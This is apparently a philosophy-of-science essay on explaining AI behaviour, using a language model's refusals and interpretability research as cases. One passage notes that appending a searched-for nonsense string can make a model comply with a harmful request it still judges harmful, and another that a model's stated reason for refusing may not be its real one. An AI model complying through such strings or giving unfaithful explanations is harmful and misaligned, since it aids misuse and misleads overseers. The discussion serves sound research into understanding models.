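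For the refusing model, let L be the activation vector at the twentieth layer, H whether the model takes the request to be harmful, and E whether it refuses. A request for a nerve agent in English, the same request in French and a request for a bomb would produce three different vectors, perhaps differing in thousands of numbers. If the model takes all three requests to be harmful, and would refuse given *any* vector that realises taking a request to be harmful, then the exact vector doesn't matter to E once we know H. Researchers could look for exceptions by swapping in the vector from another such request and checking whether the model still refuses.

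The answer also depends on which effect we want to explain. "It took the request to be harmful" doesn't explain why the refusal began with "Sorry" rather than "I can't", but the exact vector may well help explain that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal about people, in which a belief explains why someone hailed a cab and the physical state that realises the belief explains the particular way she did it.

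Woodward claims only that, given conditional irrelevance, the psychological explanation is no worse than a complete mechanistic one. Conditional irrelevance doesn't make it better, because a list of every shade, with a note of which ones Sophie pecks at, contains the same information about her pecking as "red" does. But he adds that an explanation has to show what the effect depends on, and that it isn't enough for the answer to follow in principle from some theory. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for working out what it depends on.

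Engineers can record every step that led a language model to refuse a request, but they couldn't tell from that record alone which changes to the request would have led the model to comply. They could find out by running the model on many altered requests. If they then noticed that it refused the ones it took to be harmful, they would have arrived at the psychological explanation.

### When the realisers behave differently

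Woodward's condition would be met trivially if "takes the request to be harmful" meant "is in a state that leads to refusal". Every realiser would then lead to refusal by definition, and the explanation would be that the model refused because it was in a state that makes it refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty for functionalists, who define mental states partly by what they cause. We therefore need another way to tell whether a model takes a request to be harmful, such as asking it to describe the request.

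Given such a test, we can check by experiment whether all the realisers lead to the same behaviour. If adding a certain string of nonsense to a request made the model comply, even though it still described the request as harmful when asked, then two activation vectors would correspond to the same value of H but lead to different behaviour. "It took the request to be harmful" would not fully explain why the model refused the plain version, because it also took the version with the string to be harmful and complied anyway.

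Woodward allows for exceptions like this if they are rare enough, but how often they come up depends on who chooses the requests. If one string in a trillion has this effect, ordinary users will probably never type one, and for them the psychological explanation may be about as reliable as the gas laws. But someone who wants to make a nerve agent can search for such strings, whereas nobody searches for the exceptional arrangements of molecules in a gas.

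A psychological explanation can be useful even if it has a few exceptions. Woodward thinks it plausible that neurobiological variables affect many psychological phenomena even when we hold the psychological variables fixed, and that an explanation with both kinds of variable is then better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy generalised* likewise allows for partial independence from lower-level detail. In the nonsense-string case, engineers would want an explanation that cited both how the model interpreted the request and what the string disrupted inside the model. Rupert recommends this sort of mixture, but one can accept it without denying that there is a personal level.

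If the exceptions were everywhere, the psychological variable would be a bad one. If large-scale behaviour were always this sensitive to small details, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer, an example Woodward quotes from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff.

### Judging an automated decision

A prisoner refused parole on the advice of a computer program may care more about whether the advice was justified than about how the program works. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether such advice is justified, provided it also lets us predict what the program will do. He takes Dennett's intentional stance toward such programs and does not claim that they literally believe anything.

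Zerilli points out that we accept such explanations from people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents who want to challenge the ban ask for the councillors' reasons, not scans of their brains. Human brains are also at least as hard to follow as neural networks, so it would be odd to demand much more from a machine doing a person's job. He also argues that these explanations are useful in their own right, because they are short enough to understand and we can check whether they predict further decisions.

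One of his examples is a network trained to tell wolves from huskies. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin showed in 2016 that it relied on snow in the background, which was common in the training pictures of wolves. The explanation "it took snow to be a sign of a wolf" gives us enough to reject its reason for calling something a wolf. Likewise, a prisoner who learnt that a program took her Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality could challenge her score without seeing the program's weights.

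Accurate prediction is not quite enough, however. Zerilli discusses a program that scores prisoners by their age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, and he calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable because it reflects a real correlation. By Woodward's standard it is wrong about the program, because changing a prisoner's recorded race while keeping her age and criminal history the same would not change her score. If she complained that the program had used her race, she would be mistaken.

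Zerilli thinks that we need a deeper explanation when the intentional one predicts badly, and when engineers must repair or improve a system. He also suggests that we can expect a fuller explanation of very simple programs, whose workings hardly resemble decision-making and are easy to set out in full.

We can know a system's reason for a prediction without knowing whether it is a good reason. One system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "It took asthma to be a good sign" correctly explains the system's predictions, but a doctor who relied on them might send home the patients most in need of care. She needs to know how hospitals treated those patients, and a complete account of the system's parts might not tell her.

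Zerilli was writing about networks that classify people or pictures, and he assumes they are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". It would be rash to assume this about a language model that explains its own refusals. The reason it gives may have played no part in the refusal, as with the question about fertiliser.

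## Must the parts be picked out by what they contribute to the behaviour?

An engineer who doubts a language model's explanation for refusing a request can examine the model's parts instead, but she first has to decide what the parts are. She could divide the network into layers, single units or directions in the activations. She could also divide it into odd-numbered and even-numbered units, but that would probably teach her nothing. One suggestion is that the parts must serve the molar explanation. On this suggestion, if she wants to explain why the model refuses harmful requests, she should look for parts that help it refuse them.

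"Serve" could mean three things here: that the behaviour determines which parts count as components, that the explanation must describe the components by what they contribute to the behaviour, or that the components must themselves perform psychological tasks, such as recognising harm. A car shows that these are different claims. The fuel pump is part of the mechanism by which the car speeds up and the ashtray isn't, because only the pump affects how the car speeds up. We explain the pump's role by saying that it delivers fuel to the engine, and we leave out its colour. The pump plays this role without doing any of the driving itself.

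### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

Descriptions of parts by their contributions usually start from the account of functions in *Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975). Cummins begins with dispositions. Sugar dissolves in water and most things don't, so we can ask why sugar does. Sometimes a general law explains a disposition. A cork released under water rises because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and Archimedes' principle applies to any submerged object.

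Cummins describes another strategy for explaining more complicated abilities, using the example of an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker or machine can do one job and they do these jobs in a certain order. In general, we explain a system's ability to ψ by finding simpler abilities φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ of the system or its parts, and an organisation in which exercising them amounts to ψ-ing. Cummins calls the organisation a "program", by which he means only that we could draw it as a flow chart. We can then explain each φᵢ in the same way, until we reach abilities that general laws explain.

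He uses this to define "function". A part *x* has the function of φ-ing in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s ability to ψ, if and only if *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains the ability to ψ partly by citing *x*'s ability to φ. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen round the body. The heart also makes a noise, but that isn't its function relative to this analysis, because the noise isn't part of the explanation of how food and oxygen are carried.

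On this definition, a part has a function only relative to some ability of the whole. If an assembly line makes two products, a worker's skill may matter for one but not the other. Similarly, a feature in a language model could have one function in refusing requests and another in translating French.

The definition doesn't refer to any deeper purpose a part might have. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, enabling flight would still be a function of their wings, and biologists would still want to know how the wings do it. So an engineer can find a feature's function in refusals without knowing why training produced the feature. Critics have objected that the definition leaves no room for malfunction, because a heart that can't pump would not have the function of pumping, but *dispositionalism and dysfunction* argues that this objection is flawed.

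Cummins's account also gives a reason to reject the claim that components must perform psychological tasks. He says an analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated the component abilities are, the more they differ in type from the ability we want to explain, and the more complex their organisation is. We could explain the throbbing sound of the circulatory system by the sounds of its parts, but we would learn very little, because the parts do much the same thing as the whole. We learn far more from an explanation of how a machine can solve logic problems using parts that only store ones and zeros. Parts with psychological tasks, like Baddeley and Hitch's subsystems, are at best an intermediate step in an analysis that should continue to simpler parts.

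Some analyses don't refer to parts. A person who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and we explain this by saying that she can read, pour and stir, which are abilities of the whole person. Cummins's strategy therefore covers more than mechanistic explanation, where we have to identify what each part does.

### Testing whether a part belongs

Cummins's definition presupposes a good analysis, so an experimenter can't use it to find out whether a part belongs in one. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test he called mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour, and getting the whole system to perform the behaviour changes the part's activity.

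*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with a tiny roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. One of its touch-sensing neurons, ALML, would pass if three experiments gave the right results. The worm should fail to back up when researchers disable the neuron and tap the worm's head. It should back up when they stimulate the neuron without a tap. The neuron should fire when they tap the head of a normal worm.

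The oxygen around the worm gives a different result. Without oxygen the worm would stop backing up, along with everything else it does, but tapping its head makes no noticeable difference to the oxygen. We would normally call the oxygen a background condition.

Blood flow in the human brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but Craver pointed out that preventing the increase would not stop someone from performing the task. He concluded that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

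According to Craver and colleagues, a worm has mechanisms for the things it does, such as backing up, but there is no such thing as *the* mechanism of the worm. Even when we list the parts of a stopped clock, we first imagine it running and then ask which parts contribute to that. So the behaviour determines which parts count as components, but mostly because of what "component" means. It doesn't follow that biologists must know what a worm does before they can count its neurons or trace their connections.

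Failing the test doesn't show that a part is irrelevant. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Without the bracket, pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle along by changing it. These results are the same as those for the oxygen, yet Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component. They also point out that removing one kidney may have no measurable effect because the other takes over. For these reasons, they claim only that passing the test is sufficient for being a component. This seems right, but the test alone then can't explain why the bracket counts and the oxygen doesn't.

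Their revised version adds that the experiments must all concern the same activity, at overlapping strengths. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster. Stimulating ALML far too strongly can kill it, but brushing the head never does. An experimenter who ignored the difference in strength might wrongly conclude that ALML's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills the neuron. Steering a language model carries a similar risk if the researcher adds a feature at a strength that no request would ever produce.

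### Changing the whole without touching its parts

Craver relied on Woodward's notion of an intervention, on which we can learn X's effect on Y by changing X only if the change affects Y through X alone. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this makes half of his test impossible. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches them. The folding consists in certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing, and it can't change unless at least one of these changes too. Touching the plant therefore can't change the cells by first changing the folding.

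If we keep Woodward's definition, then, nothing passes the test. If we relax it so that touching the plant counts as an intervention on the folding, we seem to have shown that the folding causes the cells' activity. Craver doesn't want to say that either, because he thinks a cause must be distinct from its effect, and the cells' activity is part of the folding.

Craver and colleagues reply that nobody has to intervene on the whole, an idea they take partly from Totte Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). In the worm experiment, the researcher changes the input (the tap) and measures both the neuron and the output (the backward movement). Together the three experiments show that the tap affects the neuron and that the neuron affects the movement. A component is whatever lies causally between the input and the output.

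Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this answer abandons Craver's aim of showing that explaining a whole by its parts differs from explaining an effect by its causes, since the new account makes the first a kind of causal explanation. They add that tapping the worm doesn't change the phenomenon, which is that the worm backs up *when* tapped. Changing that would require something like rewiring its brain. They also object that the new test doesn't identify which parts are *not* components, whereas Craver had used the old one to rule out blood flow.

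*An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2016) proposes treating the difficulty as evidence. If every way of changing the folding also changes something in the cells, and better techniques never separate the two, the best explanation is that the folding consists in what the cells do.

The reply by Craver and colleagues is good enough for someone who wants to know which parts of a language model carry the effect of a request to a refusal. The request is the input, the refusal is the output, and she can intervene on the activations in between. It makes little difference to what she does next whether she has given a special kind of explanation or an ordinary causal one. The complaint about non-components matters more to her, because it means she would not be justified in ignoring a feature just because it failed the test.

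### Are psychological analyses unfinished?

Like the cake recipe, many models in psychology explain an ability without mentioning parts. In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argue that these models are incomplete sketches of mechanisms. Suppose a psychologist explains how we remember a phone number by saying that we briefly store the sounds of the digits and rehearse them. If nothing in the brain stored or rehearsed anything, her explanation would be false. Her explanation therefore limits what the parts can be like, and neuroscientists' findings about them limit which explanations she can give. Once neuroscientists fill in the missing parts, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

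Daniel Weiskopf argued in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, also from 2011, that some good psychological models don't map onto parts like this. One of his examples is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 computer model of how people recognise objects. To recognise a cup, the model has to keep track of which edges belong to the handle and which to the bowl. It makes the units for edges of the same piece fire together, using special connections that act instantaneously. No connection between nerve cells could do that, and nobody thinks the brain contains such connections. Weiskopf holds that a model can explain how people recognise objects even if it includes useful fictions. He also notes that psychologists often group processes by what they do, and that the corresponding brain activity may be widely scattered.

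The fictional connections seem to be a gap in the explanation. By Woodward's standard, the model may well explain why hiding certain edges makes a cup harder to recognise, if hiding them affects people as the model predicts. But we can't ask what would happen if a surgeon cut one of the connections, because the brain doesn't contain them. Something else in the brain must do what they do in the model, and the model doesn't specify what.

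Scattered activity is less of a problem for Piccinini and Craver, since a component needn't be in one place. A direction in a language model's activations can involve thousands of units and still have effects that researchers can test.

It is still disputed whether a psychological model explains anything before we know about the parts. Denying that it does seems too strict to me, since "she was rehearsing the digits, and you interrupted her" is a good explanation of why someone forgot a phone number. It is fair to call the model a "sketch" of what happens in the brain, but it can already answer some questions completely.

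### Starting from the behaviour

If the behaviour settles what counts as a component, perhaps research should begin with the behaviour. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) is often cited in support of this. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right answer.

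They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of the chip. Then they disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of about 1,560 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of about as many others stopped all three games from starting. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only some of the games. The transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which happened to matter for that game and not the other two. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that they were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

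This example is more awkward for the behaviour-first view than it looks, because Jonas and Kording did start from behaviour. But "starts *Donkey Kong*" is a bad description of what the chip does, which is to fetch instructions, carry them out and store the results, whichever game is running. Disabling a transistor can show that a game depends on it without showing what it contributes, so an experimenter may correctly decide that a part is relevant and still misdescribe what it does.

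In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues ask for better descriptions of behaviour. They argue that researchers should usually work out what an animal is doing, and what steps this could involve, before looking for the neurons responsible. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) applies the argument to language models.

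Krakauer and colleagues use electric fish as one of their examples. Walter Heiligenberg's research on one of these fish, *Eigenmannia*, shows how much can be learned from behaviour alone. The fish surrounds itself with a weak electric field that oscillates several hundred times a second, and it finds objects by sensing how they distort the field. If a neighbour's field oscillates at almost the same rate, the two fields interfere, and each fish then shifts its rate away from the other's.

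To do this, a fish has to tell whether its neighbour's rate is higher or lower than its own. It does so without comparing the incoming signal with a copy of the command that its brain sends to its electric organ. Heiligenberg and his colleagues showed this by silencing the organ with a drug and replacing its signal with an artificial one at a different rate from the command. The fish still shifted in the right direction relative to the artificial signal.

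Further experiments showed that the fish compares the signals at different places on its skin, where its own field and its neighbour's mix in different proportions. The researchers then knew to look for neurons that combine the timing and strength of these signals, and they found them. A neuron that responded to tiny differences in timing would have puzzled anyone who didn't know what the fish was doing.

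The fish is a favourable case, however, because avoiding interference is one simple response that experimenters can trigger repeatedly. A language model translates, writes code, gives advice and refuses requests, and we may not have noticed everything it does.

### Starting from the parts

Researchers who look only for parts that serve behaviours they already know about will have trouble finding behaviours that nobody has described. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives an example from 2021 involving CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. Researchers who studied CLIP's units found some that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written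 name. Anyone who knew about these units could have predicted the mistake before seeing it.

Another method starts with even fewer assumptions about behaviour. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on a small language model in 2023. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few patterns at a time, called features, chosen from a long list. The researchers trained it on activations from eight billion data points, and it separated a layer of 512 units into over 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, DNA sequences and legal language. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were original units found the features much easier to interpret.

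Nobody had to decide beforehand that the model's handling of Hebrew was worth explaining. But the method selects features for how well a few of them can rebuild the activations, not for what they contribute to the model's behaviour. A feature might be easy to label but make little difference to what the model writes. Anthropic's researchers therefore also activated particular features to see whether the output changed in a predictable way. In 2025 they traced how features in larger models affect one another, using a simplified substitute for parts of the network.

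Research on mirror neurons shows the risk of identifying a part and stopping before establishing what it contributes. In the early 1990s, Italian researchers were surprised to find neurons in monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched a person do so. Nobody would have found these "mirror neurons" by looking only for what moves a monkey's hand. But scientists went on to credit them with functions ranging from understanding other people's actions to empathy, and they still disagree about what the neurons contribute.

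Discoveries like these make it unreasonable to insist that researchers identify parts by their contributions from the outset. They can find a part first and work out what it does later, but they need to know what it does before they can use it to explain anything. Finding this out for a single feature takes further tests.

### Treating neural networks as mechanisms

Kästner and Crook think that researchers should study a trained network much as biologists study an organism. Engineers choose how many layers a network has, but training determines what its units do, so the engineers have to discover that by experiment. Kästner and Crook contrast this approach with applying isolated techniques, such as highlighting the part of an image that most affected a classification. In the CLIP example, highlighting the paper label would show that the label mattered but not why.

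They borrow three steps from philosophers of biology. In *decomposition*, researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions. In *localisation*, they assign each function to a part of the system. In *recomposition*, they rebuild the system from what they have learned and check whether the result behaves like the original.

Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues, published in 2020 and 2021, on the image classifier InceptionV1. Some units in its early layers seemed to respond to curves. The researchers traced the connections back toward the input and found that units for simple patterns of light and dark fed into units for short lines, which fed into units for lines and slight curves, which fed into the curve detectors. The circuit had about 50,000 weights.

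The units might instead have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The units responded to those too. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and the resulting curve detectors responded much like the originals.

This is strong evidence about how one part of InceptionV1 detects curves. The behaviour of the whole network is classifying images, and the rebuilt circuit doesn't show how much the curve detectors help it to recognise a dog. In Cummins's terms, the researchers gave a convincing analysis of one ability, and explaining the classifications would require another analysis in which detecting curves is one of the simpler abilities.

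Rabiza adopts the same three steps and distinguishes *structural* decomposition, which divides a system by physical properties such as size and shape, from *functional* decomposition, which divides it by what the parts do. Rabiza expects researchers to combine the two eventually, as biologists do when they discover which organ performs a given function.

Some philosophers would deny that a neural network is a mechanism, because it is a set of mathematical operations that different computers can carry out, and a complete mechanistic explanation is supposed to include physical parts. Rabiza answers with Piccinini and Craver's idea that an analysis can be a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some of the structure. He adds that the missing hardware sometimes matters, for example when a self-driving car's processor is too slow to recognise what is in front of the car. The hardware seems safe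 to ignore for most questions about why a language model refused a request, since the activations hardly depend on the make of chip.

Even after leaving out the hardware, we have to decide how to divide up the rest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that the best way to divide a network depends on our purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. They reject the assumption that a network has one correct set of parts, which is implied when interpretability researchers talk of carving it at its joints. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level of parts. Some divisions are still better than others. An engineer who wants the model to stop refusing questions about trapped nerves may need finer parts than one who only wants to know which layers matter, but either can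 find out by experiment that she has chosen badly.

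## Must every psychological state have its own counterpart inside?

An engineer who has divided a network into features may hope to find one for each belief or desire that people cite to explain the model's behaviour. But even if she finds no feature that stands for harmfulness, the model may still have refused a request because it took the request to be harmful. In 1977 Daniel Dennett described a chess program for which it would have been a mistake to infer that a psychological state was absent because it had no counterpart of its own inside.

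### The early queen

Dennett's example comes from "A Cure for the Common Code", his review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett says that although the program represented plenty of other things explicitly, nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*).

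Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports Robert Cummins's suggestion of how this could happen. Suppose a program prefers to move its less valuable pieces and also prefers aggressive moves. Early in a game the less valuable pieces can't attack much, so most of the available aggressive moves are with the valuable ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program gives a move two points for each enemy piece it would attack and subtracts a tenth of the value of the piece it moves, with a pawn worth one, a knight three and a queen nine. In the opening, a pawn move that attacks nothing scores −0.1, while a queen move that attacks two pawns scores 3.1. Later, when a knight can also attack two pieces, its move scores 3.7, so the program chooses it over the queen's. No line in the program is about bringing the queen out early.

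To clarify this contrast, Dennett later defined a system as representing something explicitly if the relevant place in it contains a physical structure, such as a formula, that has a meaning and that the system can read. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without containing any statement of them. Dennett called this *tacit* representation, and the chess program's preference for getting its queen out early is also tacit.

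### Fodor's reply

The chess program looks like a counterexample to Fodor's view that every belief involves an internal representation of what is believed, and so does the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Most people would say they believed this all along, but few had an internal representation of it before anyone asked.

Fodor wanted a science of beliefs and desires. The philosopher W. V. Quine had accepted that we can't do without talk of beliefs and desires in daily life, but considered it closer to drama than to science. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, remarks that many philosophers who agreed on little else agreed with Quine about this.

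In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that his theory was about core cases, in which a belief or desire causes something in the course of a person's thinking, and that other cases are derivative. He compared this to the way people call many impure liquids "water", although it is the H₂O in them that quenches thirst. Similarly, he thought explanations by belief and desire work because they usually pick out internal states that have the right content and cause the behaviour. If no such state exists, he thought, we may still talk of a belief, but doing so doesn't explain anything. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", where "intentional causation" means that a state has its effects because of what it is about.

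Fodor also distinguished a system's representations from the rules by which it uses them. Someone who knows that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, can infer that the streets are wet without having an internal sentence that states the rule for such inferences. The chess program represents positions on the board, but it never uses a rule about when to move the queen, so Fodor's theory doesn't predict that it represents such a rule.

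This is a good answer to the charge that the theory makes a false prediction about the program, but it doesn't show that the designer's remark explained nothing. By Woodward's standard the remark explains well, because we can use it to predict what the program would do in openings it hasn't yet played. But Fodor is right that it explains a pattern of play better than it explains any one move. If someone asks why the queen moved on turn four of a particular game, "because it could attack two pawns" is a better answer, and the program does represent that.

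The deeper disagreement is about whether citing a desire can explain anything if the desire is not an internal cause. Fodor doubted that it could, and Davidson had asked what else could connect a person's reasons with her actions. Chandler answers that the function of the behaviour can connect them. On this account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, and no internal state whose function is to switch the trait on. For example, some fungi form a small loop that strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against them. People naturally say that the fungus wants to eat the worm, even though all it has inside is something that detects the rubbing.

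Chandler appeals to functions to prevent absurd attributions. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but their motion has no function, so Chandler can deny that they tacitly believe the laws. The chess program is a harder case, because Chandler assumes that its designers meant it to bring the queen out early, whereas the remark Dennett reported was a criticism. If the habit was an unwanted by-product, it had no function, and on Chandler's account the program had no desire to bring its queen out early. An opponent could still have relied on the habit. It seems simpler to say that the remark describes a disposition of the whole program, and that dispositions can explain behaviour whether or not they have a function.

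### An argument that there are no beliefs

If Fodor is right that beliefs must be separate internal causes, brain research could show that nobody has beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that it will show this if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network. *Eliminativism* is the claim that things of some kind do not exist, although people have used them in explanations. Nearly everyone is now an eliminativist about witches and about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

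Ramsey and colleagues start by saying that people ordinarily take beliefs to have a meaning, to cause behaviour and further beliefs, and to be *functionally discrete*. Beliefs are functionally discrete if someone can gain or lose one without the others changing, and if one can be active while another isn't. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten that his car keys were in the refrigerator, and nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions together *propositional modularity*.

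Their best examples concern people who have two reasons for the same thing. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. She goes there. People assume that one desire may have moved her while the other did nothing, and that there is a fact about which one did. Asking whether she would have gone without wanting to see her assistant needn't settle this, since she might then have gone to send the e-mail. Inspector Clouseau has two grounds for thinking the butler is lying. The butler says he stayed at the village hotel, which Clouseau knows is closed, and came back on a train that Clouseau knows isn't running. Clouseau may have inferred the lie from the hotel, the train or both.

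Ramsey and colleagues then describe a network that they trained to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". They coded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. These went into sixteen input units, which fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. In a standard network of this kind, hidden unit *j* takes the value

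*y*ⱼ = *s*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ),

where the *x*ᵢ are the inputs, the *w*ᵢⱼ are connection weights, *b*ⱼ is a constant called a bias, and *s* squeezes the result into the range from zero to one. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also answered correctly about some propositions that it had never met, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

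Each answer depends on many of the network's 68 weights and five biases, and each of these helps to store many propositions, so nobody can point to the ones that store "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and they could not identify any part of it as the new belief. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. If human memory is like this, nothing in us could be a belief.

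Their conclusion is conditional. They don't argue that human memory works this way, and they accept that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use their argument against such models of memory. Stich made the same limited claim, about certain sorts of network, in a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark.

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* notes that arguments for eliminativism presuppose that everyday psychology is a theory, which a better one could replace. Even if it is, only some of its explanations assume propositional modularity. The story about Alice requires two desires that can act separately. Saying that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" does not, and neither does calling someone generous. If no one had beliefs or desires that could act separately, we would have to stop saying that Alice went to the office to see her assistant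 and *not* to send e-mail, but we could still use explanations that don't require such states.

The network is a poor test of the Clouseau case. Each time it runs, it takes in one proposition and outputs a verdict on it. It never draws a conclusion from two things it has learned, so researchers can't ask which of them it relied on. Ramsey and colleagues admit that their networks are toys, but say this doesn't affect their claim, because it is conditional. Still, we would want to see a distributed network that makes inferences before concluding that such networks can't have separately active beliefs.

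The last step of the argument goes from "nothing in the network is much like a belief as people imagine it" to "there are no beliefs". But Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, and Copernicus didn't show that the planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues concede that it is a judgement call whether a new theory corrects our picture of something or gets rid of it. They support their judgement by pointing out that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" would have nothing in common that a theory of such networks could describe. Fodor suggested this phrasing to them, which is odd given his own argument about shells, banknotes and cheques.

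### Changing one thing at a time

Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that their network might store its propositions separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A word processor, for example, can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody could find it by looking, yet someone who knew how the system worked could erase that sentence without affecting the others. They concede that discovering such an arrangement in their network would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of finding it on their critics.

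Interpretability researchers have since looked inside much larger networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used 30 million features to build a substitute for part of the model, traced which features affected which others on a given request, and tested the results by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

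The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a group of features for Texas between the features for Dallas and those that lead the model to say "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, which they had found by asking a similar question about Oakland, the model said "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for saying the name of a capital hardly changed.

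Although none of these features is a single unit, researchers can change them selectively, much as someone could erase one scattered sentence. They can also ask a version of the question about Clouseau, namely whether the model worked out the state and then its capital or used a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it did both at once. Ramsey and colleagues thought this kind of answer would make no sense for a distributed network.

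The "Texas" feature restores only part of what Ramsey and colleagues denied. "Texas" is a concept, whereas a belief, such as that Dallas is in Texas, can be true or false. An active feature is also temporary. Ramsey and colleagues argue that a belief can't be a pattern of activation, because you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about kangaroos. A language model keeps what it has learned in its weights between requests. To show that it stores its beliefs separately, researchers would have to change the weights so that it forgot where Dallas is and nothing else, as Henry forgot his keys. Swapping Texas for California during a single answer doesn't test that.

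Still, the Clouseau question is about which beliefs had an effect on one occasion, so temporary activity is the right place to look for an answer. A network seems able to store its knowledge in overlapping sets of weights and still produce separate states when it uses that knowledge.

### Is everything a network does done by features?

Successes like this have encouraged the hope that a complete list of a model's features would fully explain the model. An engineer could then check whether the model was safe by going through the list. This hope relies on the *strong feature hypothesis*, that networks do everything through explicit features, each with a meaning people can understand on its own. A good deal of evidence, including the Texas experiment, supports the weaker hypothesis that networks represent many things with such features.

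Within interpretability research, critics of the strong version draw on Dennett's work on tacit representation. Suppose a network chooses chess moves with the help of an internal model of the board. It still has to work out where a knight on that board can go. It could look up an internal statement of how knights move, but then it would have to apply the statement, and if it needed another statement to tell it how, it would never finish. At some point it must do the right thing without looking anything up. Similarly, saying that a model has a feature for Arabic doesn't explain much about how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, and we would have to look at what activates it to find out.

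They also point to AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because the first led to better results across a very large number of continuations. Its preference is explicit once it has chosen, but the reason may not be found in any part of the program smaller than the entire search.

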